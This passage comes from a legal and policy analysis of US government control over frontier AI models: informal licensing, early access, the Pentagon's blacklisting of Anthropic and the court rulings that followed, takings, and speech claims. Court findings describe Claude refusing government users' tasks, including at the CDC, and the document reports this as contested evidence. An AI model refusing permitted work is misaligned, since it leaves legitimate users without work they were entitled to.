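In an article for the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner makes the fullest case that the United States now licenses frontier models. He argues that officials decide what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it, and that the action against Anthropic shows other developers what might happen if they refuse. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he objects to an unpublished process run by the president alone. Under that process, officials could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The example is hypothetical, but nothing in the published order would prevent it.

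People with very different politics have reached similar conclusions. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, has argued that the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, as Roytburg and Nolan reported. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, considers the administration's approach more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's. They object partly because an informal regime is worse for companies than ordinary licensing. A licence applicant can usually read the criteria, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal against a refusal, but OpenAI had none of these protections in June.

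Anthropic, OpenAI and Google helped to shape the framework by suggesting changes to the draft, and no company at the August meeting is known to have rejected the result. This is some evidence that participation is voluntary, but companies often help to draft rules that later bind them, so it does not show that they can refuse. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The companies consulted also had the most to gain from rules that suit large laboratories, so their consent is weak evidence of what smaller rivals would accept.

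Defenders can also point out that the window is short. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy thinks the cut to 30 may reduce the burden on developers. The public waited only 13 days for GPT-5.6 after its limited launch. But the ranking of American laboratories changes within weeks, so a developer can lose much of its lead in 30 days. The 30-day limit also does not apply to the trusted-partner stage, where GPT-5.6 spent its 13 days.

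The best reason for early access is that defenders need time to repair their systems. OpenAI found that Astra could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks. In one benchmark test, it found and used two flaws that the software's developers did not know about. If the public gets such a model on the same day as the engineers who maintain the software, attackers can start looking for flaws before anyone has fixed them. A few weeks' head start could help defenders considerably, especially at the rural hospitals and community banks that Trump wanted the order to help.

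This argument fits Astra better than GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete attack on its own. The company rated it below the Critical threshold. Yet the White House publicly held back GPT-5.6, while Astra reached the public in September without a reported request for delay. Officials may have learned from the first case, or made their requests about Astra in private. They also had less evidence in June, when OpenAI warned that benchmarks could not capture every way someone might use GPT-5.6.

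The need for time to patch is also a better reason to delay release than to let officials pick the early users. The government may know which water utility or hospital network is most exposed, which is a good reason to consult it. But the developers of widely used software need early access too, and many are foreigners, volunteers or small firms that officials in Washington are unlikely to list.

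## Contract terms and blacklisting as pressure

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 without receiving a binding order. Governments can also get developers to comply by attaching conditions to contracts. The US government buys from so many companies that it can cost a developer that refuses far more money than the disputed contract is worth.

### Declining, terminating and blacklisting

When the government dislikes a supplier's terms, its mildest option is not to buy. The supplier loses one sale, and the government needs no special power. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government may generally choose its suppliers and set its terms, as a private business does. If the Pentagon had only told Anthropic that it would buy its next model from another company, Anthropic would have had little basis to sue.

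The government can also end an existing contract. Federal contracts usually let it do so "for convenience", even if the supplier has done nothing wrong, and the supplier is paid for its work so far. Termination for default is harsher, because it puts a failure on the supplier's record and may leave the supplier paying the extra cost of a replacement.

Blacklisting an AI developer affects its other customers. Suppose an aircraft maker sells jets to the Air Force and uses Anthropic's Claude to design parts and write advertisements. If the Air Force only stops its own use of Claude, the aircraft maker can carry on as before. If the Air Force bars Claude from work on its jets, the maker needs another model to design the parts but can still use Claude for advertisements. If the Air Force bars its suppliers from all dealings with Anthropic, the maker will give up Claude because it depends on the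 Air Force's business.

By its own estimate, Anthropic stood to lose far more from government sanctions than from losing its Pentagon agreement. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of sanctions would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 alone, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated that estimate as unrebutted. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the agreement's yearly value.

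### The June memorandum

Trump set conditions for AI purchases across the military and intelligence agencies in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued on 5 June. He addressed the memorandum to officials, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law but may lose its contracts.

The White House text requires agencies to make the most advanced frontier models available to national security staff "without delay". Unlike Hegseth in January, Trump did not specify a number of days for this. He gave the Pentagon and intelligence agencies 120 days to change their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt models from several suppliers. An agency with several suppliers is less affected if one fails, and can more easily drop one whose terms it dislikes.

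Agencies must also ensure that no company can "prevent use of" a system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether the exception for approved acts covers only substantial changes or the other acts too. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies the exception to disabling and degrading as well. It is also unclear whether a usage policy gives a company the power to "prevent use". A contract clause can't physically stop anyone, but a developer could ask a court to enforce it.

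If a company has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with these policies, officials must end its contracts as far as the law permits. The rule also covers the company's work as a subcontractor, which matters because the Pentagon gets Claude through Anthropic's partners. Trump did not say how many refusals make a pattern, or give the company a hearing before officials decide. A developer that rejects a clause once is probably safe, but one that rejects it in every negotiation might lose its contracts. The same policies forbid unlawful surveillance, so a developer could argue that a clause against such surveillance supports the policies.

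Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year when they need the company for national security purposes such as urgent operations, testing or sharing threat intelligence. They must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days but do not have to publish it.

These grounds would fit the NSA's use of Claude Mythos to look for weaknesses in networks. But the agency was reportedly using Mythos by April, so a waiver under the June memorandum could only have allowed that use to continue. Outsiders may never learn whether the NSA has a waiver. A waiver also would not cancel the supply chain risk designation, which is based on a separate statute. That statute lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier but does not require it to do so everywhere, so officials could have exempted the NSA without a waiver.

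### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said publicly that it had accepted use for all lawful purposes, but that mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons were red lines. The contract tied those limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI relied on its cloud-only deployment and its classifiers for additional protection.

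In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and much of the public messaging about the deal "straight up lies". He was not a neutral judge, since he was writing about a rival on the day his company lost its largest government customer. His criticism of the contract had some merit, because a limit that follows existing law adds little to it. But OpenAI kept more practical control than Anthropic had. OpenAI's classifiers can block a request, whereas Anthropic could neither see what the military asked Claude nor stop Claude from answering.

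The deal is therefore hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's complaint that Anthropic wanted a veto. On a literal reading of the June memorandum, a company that runs the servers and filters can prevent use. The Pentagon could reply that OpenAI had accepted that the law sets the limits, so its filters enforce agreed rules. Whether that reply holds depends on what happens when a classifier wrongly blocks a lawful request during an operation, which is unclear from OpenAI's account.

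### Two statutes against one company

On 27 February, Trump ordered "EVERY Federal Agency" to stop using Anthropic's technology. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He did not sign the formal determinations until 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That week, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

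Hegseth used two statutes that both let officials keep risky technology suppliers out of government systems but differ in ways that later mattered. The California court and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describe them in detail.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Type of risk | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion of a national security system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation of covered IT products |
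| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Other steps | Consult officials and explain the decision to Congress | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| What officials can do | Exclude the supplier from providing technology for national security systems | Bar contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
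| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |

Neither statute lets the Pentagon tell its contractors to cut all ties with a company. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to do so.

On 9 March, Anthropic sued in San Francisco and petitioned the appeals court in Washington. It argued in both courts that the government was punishing it for its speech, had denied it a fair hearing, had exceeded its authority under the statutes and had acted without good reasons.

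### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252 on 26 March. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency pause. On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

She found that section 3252 covers covert interference by hostile actors, not a company openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who was also leading the contract talks. Under the department's regulations, its intelligence under secretary should have provided the risk assessment. Hegseth also told Congress that milder measures would not work, but he did not discuss any.

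Michael's main technical warning was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the company cannot access a model once it is on military systems. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model on realistic prompts, and that the Pentagon decides when to install it. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Lin took this as further evidence that officials did not believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

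Lin held that due process normally requires the government to warn a domestic company and hear its side before labeling it a security risk and barring it from contracts. She relied partly on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier about Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Officials could have skipped this step in an emergency, but Lin found none. Hearing from Anthropic first might have corrected Michael's mistake about the company's access to its models.

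Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected the company's claim that Trump had no constitutional or statutory power to issue his directive, and dismissed claims against some agencies that had taken no final action. She also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and to end its contracts by lawful means.

### The ruling in Washington

On 8 April, three D.C. Circuit judges refused to suspend the designation under section 4713 while the challenge to it continued. They weighed court interference with military supply in wartime against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the decision a "resounding victory for military readiness", according to a report carried by the radio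 station WFMD.

The same judges heard argument on 19 May and upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation overseas. This left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended", which he considered a risk that the statute covers.

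Section 4713 gives him more latitude than section 3252 gave Lin, because the risk may come from "any person" and may consist of manipulating how a product works. The two courts also saw the same incidents differently. The government stressed Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but Lin found that Anthropic had promptly helped fix the problem. In the dispute over the operation, she found only that an Anthropic executive had raised questions about the use with a software vendor. Before the sanctions, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

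Katsas's reasoning applies more widely than the majority's focus on Anthropic suggests. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, and in California the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the possibility of a refusal justifies exclusion, the Pentagon could exclude any of these developers. CCIA, an industry group that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a supply chain risk. The statute requires officials to show that milder measures are not reasonably available, but a court that defers heavily to them on this point will rarely stop an exclusion.

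On due process, the majority held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, disagreeing with the majority about the statute's definition of a supply chain risk.

### Where the cases stood in late 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree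 to a rehearing because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare, but a split panel and a conflicting judgment in California make a rehearing more likely than usual.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for the ruling from Washington. That reason for waiting ended in September.

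The two rulings concern different measures, so both apply unless a higher court intervenes. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it. It may not enforce Hegseth's ban on all other dealings with Anthropic, and the agencies that Lin found had acted unlawfully may not carry out Trump's directive. The aircraft maker would have to design parts for its Air Force jets without Claude but could still use it for advertisements.

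### Conditions on a contract

The Pentagon is right that nobody has a right to a government contract. But the Supreme Court has long held that the government may not use a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right, even when it could have refused the benefit for another reason. Lawyers call this the unconstitutional conditions doctrine.

The Supreme Court applied the unconstitutional conditions doctrine in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had funded groups fighting HIV abroad on condition that they adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Some of the groups feared that the pledge would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a six-to-two majority, distinguished conditions on how a group uses public money from conditions that use the money to control the group's speech elsewhere.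 Congress could bar groups from using its grants to promote prostitution, but it could not make them profess the government's view as their own.

On this test, the demand for "all lawful uses" looks valid because it governed what the Pentagon could do with models it was paying for. Anthropic could have accepted it and still published essays against autonomous weapons, lobbied for regulation and kept its restrictions for every other customer. The demand would probably have been invalid if Hegseth had required the company to stop campaigning for AI laws or to declare publicly that Claude was fit for autonomous weapons, because those conditions would have controlled its speech outside the contract.

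An unwise contract condition can be lawful, and a supplier can still refuse it. The harder constitutional question is how far the government may go in response to a refusal.

### Retaliation

In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects independent contractors from government retaliation for what they have said, though courts must weigh the government's interests as a buyer. The case concerned a rubbish haulier in Kansas who lost his contract after criticising the county board.

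A company has to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway.

The central question in Anthropic's case is whether officials were reacting to the company's statements or to its refusal of a deal. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that turning down the Pentagon's terms was principled but not itself speech. The D.C. Circuit majority similarly held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

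Lin relied on what officials had written. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic used the talks for "public relations" and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth accused the company of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". The same two restrictions had applied since the military first used Claude, and Anthropic had received a top-secret facility clearance during that time. Lin found no record of officials calling the company untrustworthy until the disagreement became public.

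The timing helps Anthropic less than her ruling suggests. She stressed that the sanctions came the day after Amodei's public statement of 26 February. But Hegseth had threatened the designation, and a wider ban on partners and other agencies, on 24 February, so the statement can't have caused the threat. He then acted on the deadline he had set that day. Anthropic can point to Amodei's earlier essay and interview, and to weeks of press coverage before the meeting. The government can reply that Amodei had spoken about AI safety for years without penalty, and that officials acted only when he refused the terms.

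Michael's explanation is the best evidence against the government, because he counted Anthropic's public criticism as part of the risk. A buyer may worry that a supplier will withhold its product, but a supplier's statements to newspapers reveal very little about whether it will corrupt its software. If the Pentagon had cited only the contract dispute, Anthropic's claim of retaliation would have been much weaker.

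### The vendor's veto

The Pentagon's practical argument is that commanders cannot depend on a supplier that may object during a war. Thayer, who defended the designation in court, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to what the military must be able to demand from a supplier of critical AI.

This is a strong reason not to buy from Anthropic. It also supports keeping Claude out of contractors' military work, since the Pentagon could otherwise depend on the model without knowing it. It is not a reason for an aircraft maker to stop using Claude for advertisements, or for the housing finance regulator to stop using it at all. Lin found that such measures went far beyond any reasonable effort to protect military systems. When she asked a government lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism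 of the president, he would not give a clear answer.

Even a lawful exclusion can do more damage than its terms suggest, because customers tend to be cautious. Before Lin's March injunction, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude on a Food and Drug Administration project unrelated to weapons. Hegseth's wider order was still in force then, so a narrower exclusion might have alarmed fewer companies. But a supplier that doesn't know how far the Pentagon will extend an exclusion has good reason to choose a model from a developer that has never been in a dispute with it.

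## What a company could argue in court: authority, property and speech

Anthropic sued because the government had shut it out of contracts. A developer that officials order to supply a model, or to stop offering one, would have three main arguments: that officials had no power to give the order, that they took its property without paying, and that they interfered with its speech. A court can stop the order if it accepts the power or speech argument, but the property argument usually leads only to payment, often years later.

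### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading case on a president's power over industry is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, a few hours before steelworkers were due to strike over wages, President Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies obeyed under protest and sued, and the Court ruled against Truman six to three.

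Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. Two statutes, one of them the Defense Production Act, allowed seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that Truman had not met them. The government described the Act's seizure procedure as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Black also rejected the claim that a commander in chief may take private property to keep factories working, and called that a job for lawmakers.

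A developer would adapt Black's reasoning to argue that officials may compel a company only under a power that a statute or the Constitution gives them. It would then argue that the order is invalid because no statute covers the demand and the Constitution does not supply the power by itself.

The government would reply that Truman lost because he bypassed the statutes available to him, whereas it is relying on one. It could add that not every justice in the majority shared Black's strict view. Justice Tom Clark thought a president has extensive power in a grave national emergency unless Congress has laid down a procedure for it. He voted against Truman because Congress had laid down procedures, notably the Selective Service Act's rules on seizing plants. If a model posed a sudden danger that no statute addressed, Clark's opinion would help the government more than Black's would help the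 developer.

### Jackson's three categories

Courts have since relied most on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who thought that a president's power depends on what Congress has done. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the action only if Congress has no authority over the subject. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had already provided other ways to take over a plant.

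Congress has authorised rated orders for services that a developer already sells, so the argument that no statute covers the demand is very weak. A court would give such an order what Jackson called "the strongest of presumptions", which the developer would have to overcome.

The argument that the president lacks authority is much stronger against an order to retrain a model. If the Defense Production Act does not extend that far, the developer could say that the president, like Truman, has ignored the limits Congress set on how he may direct industry. The government could reply that Congress, which has never debated retraining, did not consider the question, and that the order therefore falls in the zone of twilight.

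The authority for the June export order also depends on how a court reads the statute. If a model is "technology" and remote use is an export, Congress authorised the order. Commerce could cite the word "models" in the regulations' definition of technology, but Mayer Brown notes that the word has been there since at least 1996, long before today's AI. If the statute does not cover the order, it seems to fit best in the zone of twilight, because Congress has not refused to let Commerce control remote access and the House has voted to grant that power. Truman's position was weaker, since Congress had refused to let presidents seize plants in labour disputes five years before he did so.

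Jackson would have given a president more latitude over the export order than over retraining. He was willing to read the commander in chief's powers broadly when the president used them "against the outside world", but not when the president used them in an economic dispute at home. Keeping a hacking tool from foreign armies fits that broad reading, but cutting off a French engineer in Chicago and, in practice, every American user fits it less well.

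An unwritten request like the one OpenAI received in June does not fit any category if it is really a request, because officials need no special power to ask. The developer would first have to prove that it was actually an order, using the coercion test from *NRA v. Vullo*. If the developer succeeded, the government would have trouble naming a statute that authorized it, because Trump's executive order disclaims any power to license models under its section on early access.

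In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's argument from *Youngstown*. The company had cited procurement statutes only in passing, and the Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Her ruling has little bearing on compelled supply, because Trump had told his own agencies what to stop using, and a president has more authority over them than over a private company. A developer facing a compulsory order would do better to sue the department that issued it and identify the exact statutory language the department had exceeded.

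### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". A developer would argue that its model is property, that the government took it, and that the government paid less than the model was worth. If the court agreed, the government would owe the difference.

A developer can fairly safely claim that its model is property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the Environmental Protection Agency's use and disclosure of test data that the company had submitted to get its products approved. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property if state law treats them as property. A developer that keeps its weights secret could rely on the same rule, but it would lose the protection if it published them.

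Monsanto still lost most of its case, because its rights depended on what the government had promised when the company submitted each set of data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for trade secrets, so breaking that promise could be a taking. The law made no such promise for data submitted earlier. After 1978, the statute warned companies how the agency might use their data, and Monsanto kept submitting it. A developer that gives officials early access to a model therefore needs a written promise about who may use it and for what. Without one, the government could argue that the company shared the model voluntarily and accepted the risk.

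Even with a promise, the government could argue that it had taken very little if it ran the model on its own networks and kept the weights secret. The Court reasoned that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives its owner over competitors. The developer would still have that advantage. This argument would fail if officials passed the weights to a contractor that also builds AI models.

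*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) helps a developer more. Under a New Deal price-support programme, the government required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop, 47 per cent in one year, and in some years paid them nothing for it. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the government fined them more than $680,000. The Supreme Court held that the government must pay when it takes personal property, just as it must when it takes land. An order that reserves 40 per cent of a developer's servers without payment looks similar.

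Officials might reply that the government can require a copy of the model as a condition of selling it, just as it required Monsanto to submit test data to sell pesticides. In *Horne*, the Court rejected that argument for raisins because selling them is not a special benefit that the government grants. It said Monsanto's case was different because it involved hazardous products and information about their hazards. A model that can break into computer networks is more like a pesticide than a raisin, which would support a demand for safety tests. But an intelligence agency that wants the model for its own operations is asking for the product itself, not for information about its hazards.

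The government may have to pay even if it gives the property back. In 1943, it took control of coal mines for just over five months to prevent a strike. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co* (1951), the Supreme Court treated this as a taking. But Pewee, which owned one of the mines, had lost $36,128.96 in that time, and the Court upheld an award of only $2,241.26, about 6 per cent of that. Justice Stanley Reed, who supplied the deciding vote, agreed that there had been a taking but did not think the government had to cover every loss the mine made while it was in charge.

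The argument that the government "took" the model is weakest when officials only ban its sale. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court upheld a ban on selling objects made with eagle feathers, even though the ban removed the most profitable use of goods that people already owned. For such restrictions, courts weigh the character of the government's action, its economic impact and the owner's reasonable expectations as an investor. Anthropic could have argued that nobody expected an export ban on a chatbot three days after its release. The government would have pointed to the model's danger and the ban's duration of less than three weeks, and it would probably have won.

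Under an ordinary rated order, by contrast, the government has plainly made the developer give up computing time, but it has paid the usual price, so the developer may have no further compensation to claim.

The arguments about power and property also conflict. A company can normally sue for compensation under the Tucker Act in the Court of Federal Claims, and *Monsanto* established that this option usually rules out an injunction. But that rule assumes the taking was lawful. In the steel case, the government said the companies could seek compensation later, and Black doubted that they could recover anything for an unlawful seizure. A developer may therefore have to ask one court to strike down an order and, if it loses, ask another for compensation.

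### Patents and copyrights

Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, a patent owner cannot stop the government, or a contractor working with its authorisation, from using an invention. The owner can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation". The section applies a similar rule to copyright, so if an agency copied a developer's software without a licence, the developer could claim money but could not make the agency stop.

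The section is much less useful for obtaining a model, because it does not require anyone to hand over a file and does not cover trade secrets, which protect most of what matters in a closed model. It is unclear whether copyright covers weights, since a training process produces them rather than a person. The section would matter most for the code that runs a model, or for a patented training method that a contractor wanted to copy.

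### Customers who lose their supply

A customer that loses service because of a government order is in a weaker legal position than the developer. In *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), Omnia had a contract to buy steel at a good price. During the First World War, the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output, which made it unlawful to fill the contract. The Supreme Court agreed that a contract is property, but held that the government had frustrated this one without taking it, so Omnia received no compensation.

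A bank that lost its access to a model because of a rated order would face the same rule. It could not recover damages from the developer either, because the Defense Production Act protects suppliers that comply. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June export order, claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Under *Omnia*, that right would have given little support to a claim for compensation, so Legion was right to challenge the order itself.

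Customers do better when the government takes over what they were entitled to. In *Brooks-Scanlon v. United States* (1924), officials requisitioned a half-built ship and took over the benefit of the buyer's payments, plans and low price. The Supreme Court held that they had taken the buyer's contract. In 1931, the Court ruled for a paper company that had lost water it had a right to use after the government requisitioned electricity generated at Niagara Falls. It distinguished *Omnia* and treated the loss of the water right as a taking. A bank could use these cases if officials took over its own reserved block of servers at the price it had negotiated, but not if they ordered capacity from the developer and left too little for the bank.

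### What four months of a model are worth

Suppose a new model would earn its developer $1 billion a month for 12 months, or $12 billion, before better models replace it. (These numbers are invented.) The government reserves the model for itself for the first four months and pays $0.2 billion a month. The developer receives $8.8 billion in total, with $0.8 billion from the government and $8 billion from customers over the other eight months. If it never makes up the first four months of sales, it is $3.2 billion short.

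A court might award much less, because just compensation is normally the market value of what the government took. For temporary use, that usually means a fair rent. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), which concerned space the military had taken over, the government's valuation witness testified about fair rental value. A trucking company whose facilities the government controlled during the Second World War received their fair rental value, according to a 1960 Supreme Court decision. A ruling published by FindLaw measures compensation for a cancelled contract by the contract's value when the government cancelled it, not by the profits it would have produced.

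The court would therefore ask what an informed buyer would have paid, on the first day, for four months' exclusive use of the model. That buyer would allow for risk. If it saw an even chance that a rival would match the model immediately and halve its earnings, it would expect $0.75 billion a month, or $3 billion in total. If it also had to spend $0.25 billion a month on computing to serve customers, it would pay no more than $2 billion. The government has already paid $0.8 billion, so the developer would get another $1.2 billion instead of $3.2 billion. (This assumes that the government supplies its own computing.)

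The developer's real loss could also exceed $3.2 billion. If a quarter of its expected customers signed up with a rival during the four months and never came back, it would lose another $2 billion over the rest of the year. It might recover part of that under *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), in which the Army had taken over a laundry during World War II. The Court allowed compensation for the customers the laundry had lost, if a buyer of the business would have paid for them, but not for value that depends on an owner's unique need for the property. A developer could probably recover for customers with signed contracts, but it would struggle to recover for the research lead it might have gained by studying how the public used the model.

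### Whether training a model is speech

The First Amendment generally bars the government from forcing people to express a view or stopping them from expressing one. A developer would argue that it expresses its own values by choosing what a model will and won't say. It would add that an order to retrain or withdraw the model changes or suppresses that expression, and that the government lacks sufficient reason to do either.

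Anthropic has good evidence that it makes such choices deliberately. It trains Claude on a written constitution, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the D.C. Circuit that this training teaches the model to respect values such as privacy and political freedom. Amodei has written that it gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality".

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) offers some support. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority explained that a company engages in expression when it applies its own standards to decide what appears in a feed. A developer that writes principles and trains a model to follow them could argue that it does the same. Justice Barrett, however, suggested that if a company leaves an AI tool to decide what counts as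 hateful, there may be no human choice for the First Amendment to protect. Rozenshtein considers the First Amendment question unsettled for forced retraining.

Legal scholars disagree too. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the First Amendment generally protects model output, partly because companies shape it and partly because users have a right to receive information and to use tools to create their own speech. Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that no one with constitutional rights is communicating when a model produces output. He argued that the developer does not know in advance what the output will be, and that a model able to produce almost any statement does not convey its developer's message.

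Salib's point is persuasive for most individual answers, because Anthropic does not express an opinion when Claude corrects a spreadsheet. It is less persuasive for a rule that the company deliberately trained into the model, such as a refusal to help with surveillance. But some of the disputed uses hardly involve communication. When a model picks out a target for a drone, its output is not something the First Amendment would normally protect, so a refusal to pick targets looks more like a limit on a machine's function than like speech.

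### Usage policies and forced access

A usage policy is harder to defend as speech than training is, mainly because of *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Many law schools had restricted military recruiters because the armed forces excluded openly gay people. Congress then denied federal funds to universities that did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, reasoning that it regulated what the schools did, not what they said. Students would not mistake a recruiter's views for the school's, and the schools could still protest. The Court added that Congress could have required access directly instead of making it a condition of funding.

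The Pentagon could say the same about a demand for "any lawful use", since nobody would take a classified military operation as a statement by Anthropic. Anthropic could answer that a recruiter only borrows a room, whereas the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's own creation for purposes Anthropic opposes, though that objection is more about complicity than speech.

The rulings on Anthropic's blacklisting reached opposite results, but both fit this distinction. Judge Katsas accepted that the First Amendment "squarely protects" the company's advocacy on AI safety, in the majority opinion quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Lin took the same view of the company's public statements. Neither judge held that the limits themselves were speech.

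An order to retrain a model is more like the demand in *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), where the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites with a message she rejected. Engineers would have to write new examples and reward the model for answers the company thinks are wrong. In *FAIR*, the schools had to send emails for recruiters, but the Court considered this incidental to giving access, whereas retraining would be the whole point of the order. If training is expression at all, this is the company's best case.

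### Releasing a model as publication

A developer could also compare a ban on release to censorship before publication, which courts rarely allow. Courts began to treat computer code as speech in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required a licence. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999, reasoning that programmers use source code to communicate ideas. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code can be protected speech.

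But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, yet upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did. Weights are further from ordinary speech than the programs in these cases, because people can read source code and learn from it but can understand very little from a file of billions of learned numbers.

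Publishing a model's weights is closer to speech than selling access to a closed model, because other researchers can study, alter and build on the weights. The government has tried to stop similar publication before. According to the Western District of Washington's *State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019), the State Department told Defense Distributed, a group that published designs for 3D-printed guns, that posting its files online was an export. Officials could also call publishing a dangerous model's weights an export.

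Fable 5 was a closed service, so Anthropic could not have relied much on the value of publishing its weights. Its customers might have had a better argument, since they lost a tool for research and writing. But Lutnick's order concerned hacking and foreign armies, and he gave no sign of objecting to any opinion the model expressed. Courts apply a more lenient test to restrictions aimed at conduct, under which the government must show an important interest and must not restrict much more speech than it needs to. A worldwide ban might have failed the second requirement, though probably not the first.

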